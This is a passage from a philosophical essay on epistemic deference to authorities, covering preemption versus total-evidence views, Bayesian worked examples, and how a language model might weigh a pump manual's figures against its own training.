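Dormandy also argues that a belief resting on several reasons is more stable. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the walker still has the petals as a reason for her belief. A preemptionist can reply that her own reasons were only set aside, so she can use them again. Dormandy answers that she may have forgotten them by then, and that until the fraud was discovered, her belief rested entirely on a bogus reason.

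On her own account, proper basing, people should rest a belief on the authority's word and on every other good reason they have for it. Reasons against the belief get no weight. She says people don't have to exclude these reasons, because the authority's word has already removed their force. The authority has presumably considered them and reached the same belief anyway.

This seems lopsided, because the authority has presumably considered the reasons in favor as well. Under proper basing, the patient with the swollen ankle would ignore the swelling but count the standing a second time, the mistake that would take her from her doctor's 0.9 to about 0.96. A patient who reasons like this can end up more confident than her doctor but never less, whatever her own evidence is. Dormandy applies the account only to full authorities. A lot of ordinary expert advice comes from lesser superiors, such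 as a doctoral student's supervisor. In those cases, she thinks contrary reasons keep some force and one should move towards the other person's view without adopting it completely.

### How much is the statement worth?

The rule "use all your evidence" doesn't determine what to believe without a likelihood ratio for the authority's statement. Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.2 that her ankle is sprained, or odds of 1 to 4, and the doctor says that it is. She uses all her evidence whichever ratio she assigns to the statement, but her new credence depends on the ratio. If she thinks the doctor is twice as likely to say this when the ankle is sprained as when it is fractured, her credence rises to 0.33. A ratio of 12 raises it to 0.75, and a ratio of 36 raises it to 0.9.

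If the doctor's own credence is 0.9, the ratio of 36 gives the patient the same credence as complete deference would. That ratio may well be correct. It has to reflect how probable the doctor's statement is given everything the patient has already counted, including the swelling. So she must estimate how often a doctor who had seen an ankle this swollen would call it a sprain if it were broken, and very few patients could do that.

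Roussos (2020) starts from this problem in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. His example is a weather app that gives a 30 per cent chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. To apply Bayes' rule in the standard way, you would already need a credence that a hurricane would hit London, a credence that the app would report exactly 30 per cent, and a view of how probable that report would be if a hurricane were coming. Most people have never thought about any of these. If they did produce numbers, the result would depend on their own opinions about hurricanes, which they consulted the app to avoid relying on.

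His solution is to leave the report out of the calculation. The listener sets her credence to the expert's number and then adjusts her other beliefs to fit, using a rule that Richard Jeffrey devised for evidence too vague to state, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. One of Roussos's examples is a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain. Suppose a commuter thinks she has a 0.5 chance of being late if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. Before she checks the forecast, her credence in rain is 0.2, so her chance of being late is 0.18. After she adopts the forecast's figure, it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34.

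The commuter's own opinion about the rain doesn't affect the new figure, but her knowledge of the traffic still counts in full. This is much closer to Zagzebski than to Dougherty, since Zagzebski also limits preemption to questions on which the authority knows better. Roussos offers the rule as a model for ordinary people who treat an expert as ideal, not as a replacement for Bayes' rule for perfectly rational agents. The rule also can't handle disagreement between experts. If a second forecaster says 30 per cent, the commuter moves to 0.3 and the first forecast no longer has any effect. Roussos therefore gives a usable rule to a listener who can't supply a likelihood ratio, but following it is a form of deference.

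### Can a judgment make the evidence behind it redundant?

The ratio of 36 illustrates what philosophers call screening off. A detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene because they would show that he had been there. If she already knows he was there, the prints are no further evidence of his guilt, so his presence screens off the prints. Likewise, if a doctor's credence fully reflects the swelling, it screens off the swelling, and the total-evidence view gives the same number as preemption.

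The detective example comes from Weatherson's *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), which is about a person's own judgments. Say I look at some evidence and conclude that a claim is true. I now also know that a generally rational person, namely me, has concluded this. Treating the evidence and my conclusion as two separate reasons would be double counting. According to the principle that judgments screen evidence, my conclusion replaces the evidence. Weatherson thinks this principle is false, and that several popular theories about disagreement and self-doubt depend on it.

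One of Weatherson's arguments involves Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift. Doctors at that stage are usually too cautious. Helen isn't, but she has no reason to think she is an exception. She concludes that a patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a certain drug, though tests would rule out some realistic conditions in which it would harm him. If her conclusion replaced the medical evidence, all she would have is "a doctor who is probably being too cautious thinks this is probably the right dose", and she should skip the tests. Weatherson calls skipping them a horrible breach of good practice, because a general fact about tired doctors doesn't change what the symptoms show, which is that the drug could be dangerous.

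Weatherson also argues that the principle leads to a regress. If my judgment replaces my evidence, I can make a new judgment based on the first, which then replaces the first, and so on until I have no evidence left. One way to stop the regress is to say that a rational judgment is one I would stick to after learning that I had made it. Weatherson's counterexample is someone who knows he is slightly overconfident about baseball. When his credence that the home team will win is 0.75, it ought to be 0.73. But once it is 0.73, it ought to be about 0.71, and the only credences he could stick to are 0, 0.5 and 1. None of those can be right if he knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win.

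None of this refutes preemption, because the regress comes from applying the principle to every new judgment of one's own, and a preemptionist applies it only to an authority's. The case for screening is also stronger with an authority's judgment, since the doctor is more skilled than the patient at reading an ankle, whereas Helen is no more skilled than herself. But *A puzzle about experts, evidential screening-off and conditionalization* (2020) argues that screening by experts sometimes leads to very unintuitive conclusions, even when the expert is certain about the evidence. According to the same paper, rejecting it means giving up either deference to experts or updating by Bayes' rule.

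### "Defer unless"

If preemption is wrong, do we owe experts anything beyond treating what they say as good evidence? Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what positive duties towards people who know better could remain, given the ordinary rules of evidence and the risk that authorities abuse their position. A duty to take account of what they say is easy to defend, since ignoring a doctor's verdict is a mistake in the same way as ignoring an X-ray. It is harder to derive a duty to consult the doctor from the total-evidence view, because that view is about the evidence one already has.

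A duty to defer by default would be stronger than either, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes something like it for people who use AI systems. He thinks a few such systems, for instance some that read medical scans, may be reliable enough to count as authorities. But he rejects preemption, partly because these systems often give no reasons. A radiologist who sets her own reasons aside for a bare verdict has nothing to put in their place. He says that the output should be a "contributory" reason, added to the user's own. In practice, the user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

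1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

Lange's rule does not seem to involve weighing. Suppose none of the four conditions applies, and two radiologists doubt the system's verdict, one slightly and one strongly, because of features in the scan that the system has also analyzed. If they were weighing their reasons against the verdict, the one with stronger doubts should end up less confident in it. Under Lange's rule, both defer. Lange does say that users should give the output "significant epistemic weight" and keep their own reasoning engaged, but they use that reasoning only once one of the conditions applies. A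 user can then give the system her reasons and ask it to reassess, or weigh them against its answer.

The rule is very close to Grundmann's version of preemption. Lange's fourth condition is nearly the same as Grundmann's requirement that the layperson have no evidence the expert lacks, and Grundmann also lets a patient take account of other doctors who disagree. Some preemptionists have been moving toward similar views. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower thesis that allows rational disagreement with authorities in a limited range of cases. Lange still differs from them mostly on what happens after a condition applies and on how hard the user should look for signs that one does. His main practical argument for looking is that experts who stop checking will lose the skill to notice when the system is wrong.

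Lange writes about people who defer to machines. When the machine is the one deferring, as when a language model relies on a pump manual, some of the conditions carry over better than others. Domain mismatch carries over easily, since the pumps a manual covers are usually listed in it. Evidence of repeated errors is rarer because a model seldom has access to a manual's track record, though it may detect other impossible figures on the same page. A conflicting authority is easy to recognize if it is a second document in the input, but much harder if it was part of the model's training data, because the model may be unable to distinguish the maker's own figures from those in an anonymous forum post.

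The fourth condition is the most difficult. The model would have to judge whether the manual's writers had considered whatever supports its own figure of 60. They must have known the general tables for bolts of that size, so those tables give the model no reason not to defer. They can't have known about a recall issued after the manual was printed, and the model could tell this from the dates if it has them. But for much of what a model has learned, it has neither a source nor a date. Lange suggests that a doctor with new evidence put it to the authority and ask for a fresh assessment, but a model can't do this with a manual.

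## Does full deference lead to fewer errors than weighing?

Zagzebski borrowed from Raz the argument for preemption that deferring fully to an authority leads to fewer errors than weighing its view with one's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the track record argument. She considers it the strongest support for preemption but thinks it fails.

The investor's adviser is right about shares more often than she is. She could make up her own mind first and then give the adviser's view extra weight whenever they disagree. Sometimes this will change her decision, and sometimes it won't. Raz says her error rate falls to the adviser's when she ends up siding with the adviser, and otherwise stays as high as it was. So she can match the adviser's record only by letting the adviser's judgment replace hers altogether.

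Zagzebski also cites experiments that compare rats with people. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on about 75 per cent of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow that expert's advice every time.

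But someone who weighs all her evidence and thinks green is three times as likely as red should also choose green every time. The people in the experiments went wrong by spreading their guesses in proportion to the probabilities, which the total-evidence view doesn't require. Lackey similarly argues that people would do as well as the rats if they kept all their own reasons and treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them every time.

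She does see why the argument is attractive. Suppose I know that I am bad at noticing sexism and that my colleague is good at it. If I weigh my colleague's verdict on a remark alongside my own unreliable reasons, I will probably do worse than if I take her word for it. My bias could also affect how I weigh them. So it matters how well the person weighs reasons.

### An authority and a reader

Suppose an authority answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a reader working alone answers them correctly 70 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the reader is equally likely to be wrong whether the authority is right or wrong. "Yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and the reader knows both success rates.

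The authority and the reader agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent of the questions. Both are right on 63 of those 66, so a shared answer is right about 95 per cent of the time. They disagree on the other 34 per cent. The authority is right on 27 of those 34, or about 79 per cent, and the reader is right on the other 7.

Raz's rates are therefore slightly off. When the reader agrees with the authority, she is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, less often than the authority is overall. When she overrules it, she is wrong about 79 per cent of the time, far more than her usual 30. But Raz is right that she shouldn't overrule it. If she stuck to her own answer in a random half of their disagreements, she would get 80 per cent of all the questions right, compared with 90 if she always deferred.

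If an authority is right on 90 per cent of questions and a reader is right on 70 per cent, a reader who weighs correctly gives the authority's answer odds of 9 to 1 and her own 7 to 3. When they agree, she multiplies the odds and gets 21 to 1, or a credence of about 0.95. When they disagree, she divides the authority's odds by her own and gets 27 to 7 in favor of the authority's answer, or about 0.79. She therefore gives the authority's answer every time, just as a preempting reader does, and both are right on 90 per cent of the questions. Raz's argument works only against people who give an authority too little weight.

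The two readers differ only in how confident they are. A standard way to score confidence is to square the difference between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A preempting reader whose credence is always 0.9 has a mean squared error of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.090. The weighing reader's is about 0.084, because the document is more likely to be right when her own judgment agrees with it, and she adjusts her confidence accordingly.

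This advantage is small and easy to lose. If the reader thinks she is right 85 per cent of the time but is actually right only 70 per cent of the time, her credences will be about 0.98 and 0.61. She still gives the same answers, but her mean squared error rises to about 0.096, and she would have done better to defer. So weighing helps only readers who have a fair idea of their own reliability (whether language models do is a separate question).

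This example shows that complete deference isn't always the most accurate policy, even when the reader knows that the authority is better. Preemptionists could reply that a difference of 0.006 hardly matters. But Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, say that preemption is false once one adds reasonable assumptions about reliability to the formal framework that Grundmann and his colleagues use.

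### Suspending judgment on disagreements

Keren's proposal to suspend judgment on disagreements reduces errors in this example. The reader believes only the shared answers, so her false beliefs fall from 10 per cent of the questions to 3 per cent.

She also gives up a lot of true beliefs, which fall from 90 per cent to 63. If suspending judgment means having a credence of 0.5, she scores 0.25 on every disagreement, whereas a reader who defers with a credence of 0.9 averages about 0.175 on the same questions. The authority is still right 79 per cent of the time when they disagree, so being undecided throws away information. The whole example looks like this:

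| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own judgment, credence 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.210 |
| Complete deference, credence 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.090 |
| Weighing, credence 0.95 or 0.79 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.084 |
| Suspending on disagreement, credence 0.95 or 0.5 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 0.114 |

Another way to count errors is to give one point for a true belief, none for suspending judgment, and a penalty for a false belief. On the disagreements, believing the authority yields 27 true beliefs for every 7 false ones, so it scores higher than suspending judgment only if the penalty is less than about 3.9 points. With a penalty of 2, a reader who defers scores 70 points on a hundred questions, and a reader who suspends judgment on the disagreements scores 57. With a penalty of 6, their scores are 30 and 45.

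A preempting reader can also be cautious, but only by believing none of the authority's answers, because she treats them all alike. She should believe all of them if a false belief loses her less than 9 points and none of them if it loses her more. If it loses her 10, she scores 0, while the reader who takes disagreement into account scores 33.

Keren says his objection assumes that our goals are to believe truths and avoid errors. If the goal is instead to have attitudes that fit the evidence, he thinks Raz's argument might work for belief. That seems too generous to Raz. Whether a credence of 0.9 or 0.79 fits the evidence depends on whether the reader's own judgment is part of the evidence, and the two sides disagree about that.

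### Keeping one's own answer when certain

Lackey suggests three policies that she thinks would beat always deferring. The first is to follow an authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. The second makes an exception when one knows that it is wrong, and the third when what it says is highly doubtful. All three require readers to use their own reasons on the question.

A reader can make fewer errors than she would by always deferring if she uses her own answers only where she is more reliable than the authority. Suppose she can identify a tenth of all the questions where she is right 99 per cent of the time, while the authority is right 90 per cent of the time on those and on the rest. If she uses her own answers on that tenth and defers on the others, she is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 90.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 90 per cent if she always defers.

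This depends on how reliable she is when she feels certain. If she is right only 80 per cent of the time on that tenth, her total falls to 89 per cent. The policy of making exceptions only when she knows better has a similar problem. Nobody can know something false, so following this policy would never add errors. But people who wrongly think they know better will believe they are following it.

Defenders of deference can also reply, as they did about the comet and the clear sky, that the source isn't an authority on that tenth and ought to be asking the reader about it. Complete deference never applied to questions on which the reader does better, and if there are no such questions, she has no reliable way to pick out the authority's mistakes.

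This reply works if people are authorities on single claims, but less well if they are authorities on whole subjects, which is how we normally talk. A cardiologist is an authority on hearts, even if one of her patients knows better than she does what his resting pulse was this morning. More importantly, the reply changes the rule that the track record argument supports from "always defer" to "defer except where you are more reliable", and the reader must still find out where that is. Lackey complains that this is just the weighing view. She is right that it involves looking at one's own evidence, but a preempting reader would do so only to decide whom to rely on, so the two views aren't quite the same.

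The reply doesn't help with the original example either. In that example, the authority is better than the reader on every question. She can't tell when it has made a mistake, but she can tell when a mistake is more likely, and that is enough to make her credences more accurate than the authority's.

### Formulas for deferring

Let S be the reader's credences before she hears from the authority, S* her credences afterwards, and A the authority's credences. Complete deference on a claim p is then:

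S*(p) = S(p | A(p) = x) = x

Under this formula, if the authority's credence in p is x, the reader's should be x too, whether she began at 0.1 or at 0.8. Because her earlier credence makes no difference, the formula is a natural way to express preemption in numbers.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that rules of this type lead to contradictions if we apply them to every question and the expert might doubt her own expertise. Suppose I defer to the best-informed doctor in a hospital, whoever that is. Dr. Osei is the best informed, but she isn't sure of it. If I suppose that she is, I am certain of it under that supposition, but the rule tells me to adopt all her opinions, including her doubt about this. I would avoid the contradiction if I deferred to her only about ankles.

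Their alternative is that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this amounts to expecting that person's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They also discuss a local version, limited to decisions that depend on a particular question, such as tomorrow's weather.

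Being right more often isn't enough to meet that local standard. Suppose a ticket costs 15 cents and pays a dollar if a certain claim is true. The reader's own evidence gives her a credence of 0.7 in the claim, and she hasn't yet heard from an authority that is right 90 per cent of the time. If she buys the ticket, she can expect to gain 55 cents. If she lets the authority's credences decide, she will buy when it says "true" but not when it says "false", because its credence of 0.1 then makes the ticket worth only 10 cents. Her expected gain is about 53 cents, so she would rather decide for herself, even though the authority is right more often than she is. If her own credence were 0.5, she would prefer to let the authority decide.

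This is because missing a winning ticket costs far more than buying a losing one, so even the weighing reader's credence of 0.21 after the authority says "false" is high enough to make buying worthwhile. Keren points out in a footnote that Raz's argument about shares also needs an assumption about how bad each mistake is. It works if wrongly selling and wrongly keeping the shares are equally bad, but not necessarily otherwise.

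The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a different rule for a reader who has evidence that the authority lacks. She should treat the authority as a "guru" and believe what it would believe if it had her evidence as well. If e is the extra evidence, the rule is:

S*(p) = S(p | A(p | e) = x) = x

The patient who forgot to tell her doctor that she heard a crack when she fell is in this position. If she thinks a crack is three times as likely with a fracture as with a sprain, she might estimate that the doctor would lower the probability of a sprain from 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) to 0.75 (3 to 1). But torn ligaments can also make a popping sound. A doctor who knew how common that was might barely lower her estimate, and the guru rule would then keep the patient close to 0.9.

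Under this rule, the patient has to guess how an expert would interpret the crack. If she is bad at this, ignoring the crack could be more accurate than using it. The obvious solution is to tell the doctor about the crack. The rule also gives her less independence than it seems to, because it counts the crack but not her general opinion about her ankle or her own view of what the crack means.

The guru rule can explain why weighing did better in the example with the authority and the reader. A reader who weighs believes what the authority would believe if it knew her opinion. The authority doesn't know when she disagrees. If she told it, and it knew that she was right 70 per cent of the time and that her errors were independent of its own, its credence should fall from 0.9 to 0.79.

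### When one isn't sure that the authority is better

In both rules, the reader takes the authority's superiority for granted. Weighted deference allows for doubt about it. Let q be the claim that the authority is better placed than the reader on p. Then:

S*(p) = A(p) × S*(q) + S(p) × S*(not-q)

The reader averages the authority's credence with her own, weighting the authority's by how probable she thinks it is that the authority is better placed. If the authority's credence is 0.95, hers is 0.2 and she is 0.9 confident that the authority is better placed, she gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.875. Dougherty also averaged credences, but he weighted them by how expert someone is. Here the authority can get a high weight even if the reader thinks it is only slightly better placed, as long as she is confident that it is.

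The figures fit the pump manual from the first example, where preemption gave a credence of 0.95 and Bayes' rule gave 0.83. When trust is 0.99, weighted deference gives about 0.94. It gives exactly 0.95 only when trust is 1, because at any lower trust the reader's own credence still affects the result.

This is the case for saying that preemption is correct only at full certainty. A reader who might have misjudged the authority has some chance of being the better judge herself, and accuracy requires her to allow for that chance. Hardly anyone should be completely certain that another person knows better, so the total-evidence view is right about nearly every actual case. (The weights use the reader's trust after she has heard the statement, so she can lower it if the authority says something absurd.)

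If this is right, preemptionists don't have to give up much. An ordinary patient should be very sure that her doctor is better at judging X-rays than she is, so her own opinion will make almost no difference to the result. Preemptionists can also say that her opinion matters only if the doctor is not really an authority, and that preemption was never meant to cover that case. But they have to give up the claim that judging someone to be an authority is enough to make one's own reasons irrelevant.

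Weighted deference also has a limitation. It is still an average, so when two people agree, it can't produce more confidence than the more confident of them already has. In the example with independent errors, the reader is certain that the authority is better, so under the formula her credence is always 0.9. That scores 0.090, which is worse than the 0.084 from ordinary weighing. The formula is suitable only if the reader has nothing to add to what the authority has already taken into account.

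### Counting the same evidence twice

The central question about double counting is whether the patient has anything to add to her doctor's judgment. She started from the doctor's 0.9 credence in a sprain, counted her ability to stand again, and ended up at about 0.96. The doctor already knew that she could stand, so hearing that she has noticed it too is no reason for the doctor to be more confident of a sprain. If 0.96 were the better credence, the doctor ought to adopt it.

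A layperson's opinion can be useful even if the expert has considered all the layperson's evidence, as Grundmann expects. If an accountant and her client add up the same column of figures and get the same total, the accountant can be more confident in it, because she and her client make mistakes independently. Counting both opinions is double counting only if the second would repeat the first one's mistakes.

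A reader who has learned from the authority's own sources is likely to repeat its errors. Suppose everything she knows about a subject comes from the authority's book, which is right on 90 per cent of the questions. She remembers what it says on 75 per cent of them and remembers the opposite on the rest. She is then right on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. The independent reader has the same success rate, so she might well think that her judgment deserves as much weight as his.

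Her own answer deserves no weight once she has the book open. It matches the book's on 75 per cent of the questions, and she has misremembered the book on the other 25 per cent. The book is right on 90 per cent of the questions in each group, so whether her answer matches is no evidence of whether the book is right. If she weighs her answers as the independent reader does, giving the book's answer a credence of 0.95 when hers matches and 0.79 when it doesn't, her mean squared error is about 0.095, compared with 0.090 if she defers.

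The total-evidence view also implies that a reader with the book open should give no extra weight to her memory of it, because that memory adds no further evidence. But to follow this view she has to know where her opinions came from, and preemption doesn't require that. If she can't tell, deferring to the book keeps her from counting it twice, though it makes her slightly less accurate whenever her opinion was independent.

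The loss can be larger when the reader has several sources. Suppose three websites contradict the authority, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, their agreement gives odds of 343 to 27, or about 12.7 to 1, against the authority's 9 to 1. The reader should side with the websites, with a credence of about 0.59, and a preempting reader would be wrong more often than not in such cases. If two of the websites copied the third, the three count as one source, and the authority's answer is still more likely to be right, with a probability of 0.79.

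A language model whose training included an earlier edition of the pump manual would be much like the reader with the book. If it remembers 60 because the old edition gave 60, that memory isn't independent evidence against the new edition's 45. Its memory of the maker's figures could still be right on most questions, so a good overall record wouldn't show that its opinion should count.

A tester could learn more by comparing the model's answers with the manual's on questions whose correct answers are already known. In the two examples, the independent reader agrees with the authority 66 per cent of the time and the copying reader 75 per cent, a difference that a few hundred questions would usually reveal. The disagreements are even more informative, because if the authority is noticeably less accurate on those questions than on the others, the reader's opinion contains some information of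 its own.

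## What should one do when an authority says something absurd?

The readers in those examples could never tell which of the authority's answers were wrong, but sometimes a wrong answer is easy to spot. In a case from Zagzebski, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski thinks, as nearly everyone does, that the patient may refuse.

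It is harder to explain how a preempting patient could refuse. She believes that so many pills would kill her, but the doctor's word replaces her own reasons about her health, including this one. Lackey raises the same problem with the example of a churchgoer whose pastor is her authority on morality. The pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this, but on Lackey's reading preemption stops her from using any of it, so she would be rational to believe him.

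Lackey also asks how the claim could strike her as absurd, since it is absurd only in light of everything else she knows about women and men. She needs that knowledge to have something to compare the pastor's statement with, but Lackey says that using it means weighing his statement against her own reasons.

According to Grundmann, the churchgoer can notice the absurdity because her preempted reasons can still make the pastor's claim feel false, as with the rope around the equator. But this doesn't settle whether she may act on the feeling.

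### Doubting the doctor instead

Zagzebski replies that the patient can withdraw her judgment that the doctor is an authority. She trusts her belief that nobody should take so many pills more than she trusts that judgment, so the judgment is what she should give up. Elga similarly says that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain of having picked one.

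Lackey objects that many people don't withdraw their trust when an authority says something absurd. People raised among white supremacists, for instance, may go on regarding their leaders as authorities whatever they teach, and Zagzebski has to grant that these people are rational to believe what they are taught. Lackey also repeats her complaint that deferring with exceptions is just weighing the authority's view against other reasons.

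Grundmann defends preemption, but he also rejects Zagzebski's reply. He argues that a preempted reason has no weight, so it can't overturn the judgment that preempted it. For example, someone told that a blue light is shining on a widget can't use the widget's blue appearance as evidence against this, however vivid it is and however many other people see it.

This is right about the widget but doesn't carry over to the pills. If the story about the light is true, one should expect the widget to look blue. If it looked bright red, that would be a good reason to doubt the story. An order to take 4,000 pills an hour is like the widget looking red. A competent doctor would almost never give that order, so it is evidence about the doctor as well as the pills.

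In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz discusses a version of this problem for orders and distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The mistake is clear, though the total may be off by less than one. A total that is off by thousands may go unnoticed until someone redoes the sum.

Raz points out that an authority would still be useful if people could disregard its clear mistakes, because they can recognize a clear mistake without going back over the reasons for the order. An exception for great mistakes would defeat the purpose of having an authority, since a great mistake may not be clear and people would have to go over the reasons for every order to find one. Raz takes no position on whether clear mistakes do release people from an order.

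The most obvious errors in a manual aren't always the most serious. If a pump manual gives the torque as 45 newton metres and adds "35 pound-feet" in brackets, the mistake is clear but small, because 45 newton metres is about 33 pound-feet. If it prints 90 newton metres instead of 45, the number looks ordinary, but the bolt may snap.

The pills are a clear mistake. The patient doesn't need pharmacology to see it, only a rough idea of how many pills people take. That is still something she knows about medicine, so with Raz's distinction she needs less of her own reasoning, but she still needs some.

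### Two ways to read a duty to defer

Whether the patient may withdraw her trust depends on what exactly preemption requires of her. There are two ways to put it:

1. If she judges that the doctor is an authority on a question, then she must defer to the doctor on it.
2. She must make it the case that, if she judges that the doctor is an authority on a question, she defers to the doctor on it.

Philosophers call the first a narrow-scope requirement, because the "must" covers only the second half of the sentence. The second is wide-scope, because the "must" covers the whole conditional. The patient can satisfy the narrow-scope requirement only by deferring to the doctor, but she can also satisfy the wide-scope one by ceasing to regard the doctor as an authority on her dose.

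The narrow-scope version has a problem even when nobody says anything absurd. Suppose the patient decides that a man at a party is an authority on hearts, but only because he is charming and she is drunk. The narrow-scope version requires her to believe what he tells her about hearts, while the wide-scope version also allows her to stop treating him as an authority.

Lackey's objection assumes the narrow-scope version, on which the patient's own reasons stop counting once she recognizes the doctor as an authority. On the wide-scope version, the doctor's word replaces her reasons about the dose only while she regards him as an authority on it, and she can use those same reasons to decide whether to keep regarding him as one.

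If the patient can always stop treating the doctor as an authority instead of deferring, she could do so every time she disagrees. The wide-scope requirement doesn't determine which option she should take, so preemptionists need a separate rule for when to withdraw trust.

### The manual that prints 4,500

Zagzebski's and Elga's replies suggest that one should stop trusting a source on a point if its claim was less probable beforehand than the possibility that one had misjudged the source. Both probabilities have to be reasonable, so a patient can't justify rejecting a diagnosis by being unreasonably sure that she is healthy.

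Suppose the scan of the pump manual has lost a decimal point, so it gives the torque as 4,500 newton metres. Before reading it, the model has a credence of 0.000001 that the torque is 4,500, and a credence of 0.01 that it is wrong to trust the manual on this figure. Because the first credence is far lower than the second, the model should stop trusting the figure and tell the technician. If the manual gives 45, which had a credence of 0.2, the model should defer to it.

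The rule gives the right answer here, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with ten million tickets, and newspapers get such numbers wrong one time in a thousand. Any given number had a probability of 0.0000001 beforehand, well below 0.001, so by this rule, readers should never trust the printed number. But they clearly should, because a misprint could have produced any of the other numbers and would hardly ever have produced this one. The odds that the number is correct are still about 999 to 1.

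So the comparison should be with the probability that the source is untrustworthy *and* would make this particular claim. Suppose that one untrustworthy manual in a hundred prints 4,500 for a bolt like this, because lost decimal points are a common fault, and, for simplicity, that a trustworthy one prints 4,500 only if it is correct. The probability that the manual is untrustworthy and prints 4,500 is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The probability that it is trustworthy and prints 4,500 is 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001. The odds are therefore about 100 to 1 that the manual is untrustworthy, and the model shouldn't trust the figure.

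This applies Bayes' rule to the source, and it partly brings back the total-evidence view through the choice of authority. The model's belief about the bolt depends on whether it trusts the manual, which depends on all its evidence, including how plausible it finds the figure. So Lackey is right that a preempting reader can't do entirely without her own reasons.

The two views still differ on ordinary figures, because once a figure passes the test, the preempting model's own reasons have no further effect. If the model follows the simple rule, this creates an odd jump at the threshold of 0.01. When the manual prints a figure to which the model had given a credence of 0.011, the model defers completely, and its credence rises to the manual's reliability of 0.95. If its credence had been 0.009, it would have rejected the figure and stayed at 0.009. With the likelihood ratio of 19 from the first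 example, a weighing model would go from 0.011 to about 0.17, and from 0.009 to about 0.15.

It is hard to see why such a small initial difference should matter so much. A preemptionist could avoid the jump by letting trust fall gradually as claims become less plausible, but that is the total-evidence view, because the model's own reasons would then affect its credence in every figure.

### Reasons from outside the subject

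Grundmann's own solution relies on the reasons from outside the expert's domain, which he thinks preemption leaves untouched. He lists three main kinds:

- She may know what other experts think, or even what many laypeople think. If an expert at mental arithmetic is right 90 per cent of the time, and 1,000 people who are each slightly better than chance independently agree on a different answer, their agreement outweighs the expert's.
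- The claim may be inconsistent. Five friends share a restaurant bill of 242 euros, and one of them calculates that each owes 450. Nobody has to redo the division to see that a share can't be larger than the whole bill.
- The claim may conflict with another subject. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a listener can object that potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up.

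The patient can use the first kind. If doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, she would have heard about it, so her doctor must be in a small minority. This wouldn't satisfy Zagzebski, who thinks the outrageousness of the prescription is enough on its own. She deliberately avoids the version with 40,000 pills an hour, because taking that many might be physically impossible, which would give the patient a reason from outside medicine.

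Grundmann also accepts that if the patient lives in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, she has no such reason, and it would be rational for her to believe that she should take the pills. Many people will find this unacceptable. He considers the reply that she should get a second opinion when her life is at stake, but says that this applies equally to ordinary prescriptions. He reaches the same conclusion about an isolated churchgoer and her pastor. By his count, people can reject the claim in the other six of the eight cases he discusses.

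On his account, the model can use elementary physics to reject 4,500. To apply 4,500 newton metres with a one-metre wrench, the technician would have to hang about 460 kilograms from its end. The model has also read many torque tables, which look like the first kind of reason because they record what other engineers think. But then its reasons for 60 are of the same kind, so the manual's 45 doesn't preempt them either. If other experts' opinions always count as outside evidence, preemption applies to much less of what a model knows than it seems to.

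### When the absurd claim is true

Grundmann argues that patients should set aside their sense of absurdity, mainly because experts often say true things that seem absurd to laypeople. According to relativity theory, two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. The World Trade Center towers took 14 to 16 seconds to collapse, when an object falling freely from the top would have taken about 9. Engineers' simulations show that a building can come down that fast without explosives, though many people find it obvious that it can't.

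Another of his examples is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the car that is behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors, always one without the car, and offers to let her switch. Switching wins two times in three, because her first choice has only a one in three chance of being right, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the other closed door. But about 85 per cent of people stay with their first choice, because the two remaining doors seem equally good.

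A contestant in the Monty Hall problem might be 99.9 per cent sure that the doors are equally good. If she thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she had misjudged the mathematician who told her to switch, then under the rule for withdrawing trust she should ignore him. The rule requires reasonable credences, and her confidence about the doors isn't reasonable, but she can't see that herself. Grundmann cites research by the psychologists Kruger and Dunning suggesting that incompetent people tend not to notice their incompetence. He also describes an anti-expert bias, which arises because experts' claims are often new and unintuitive and so are more likely than other claims to feel wrong.

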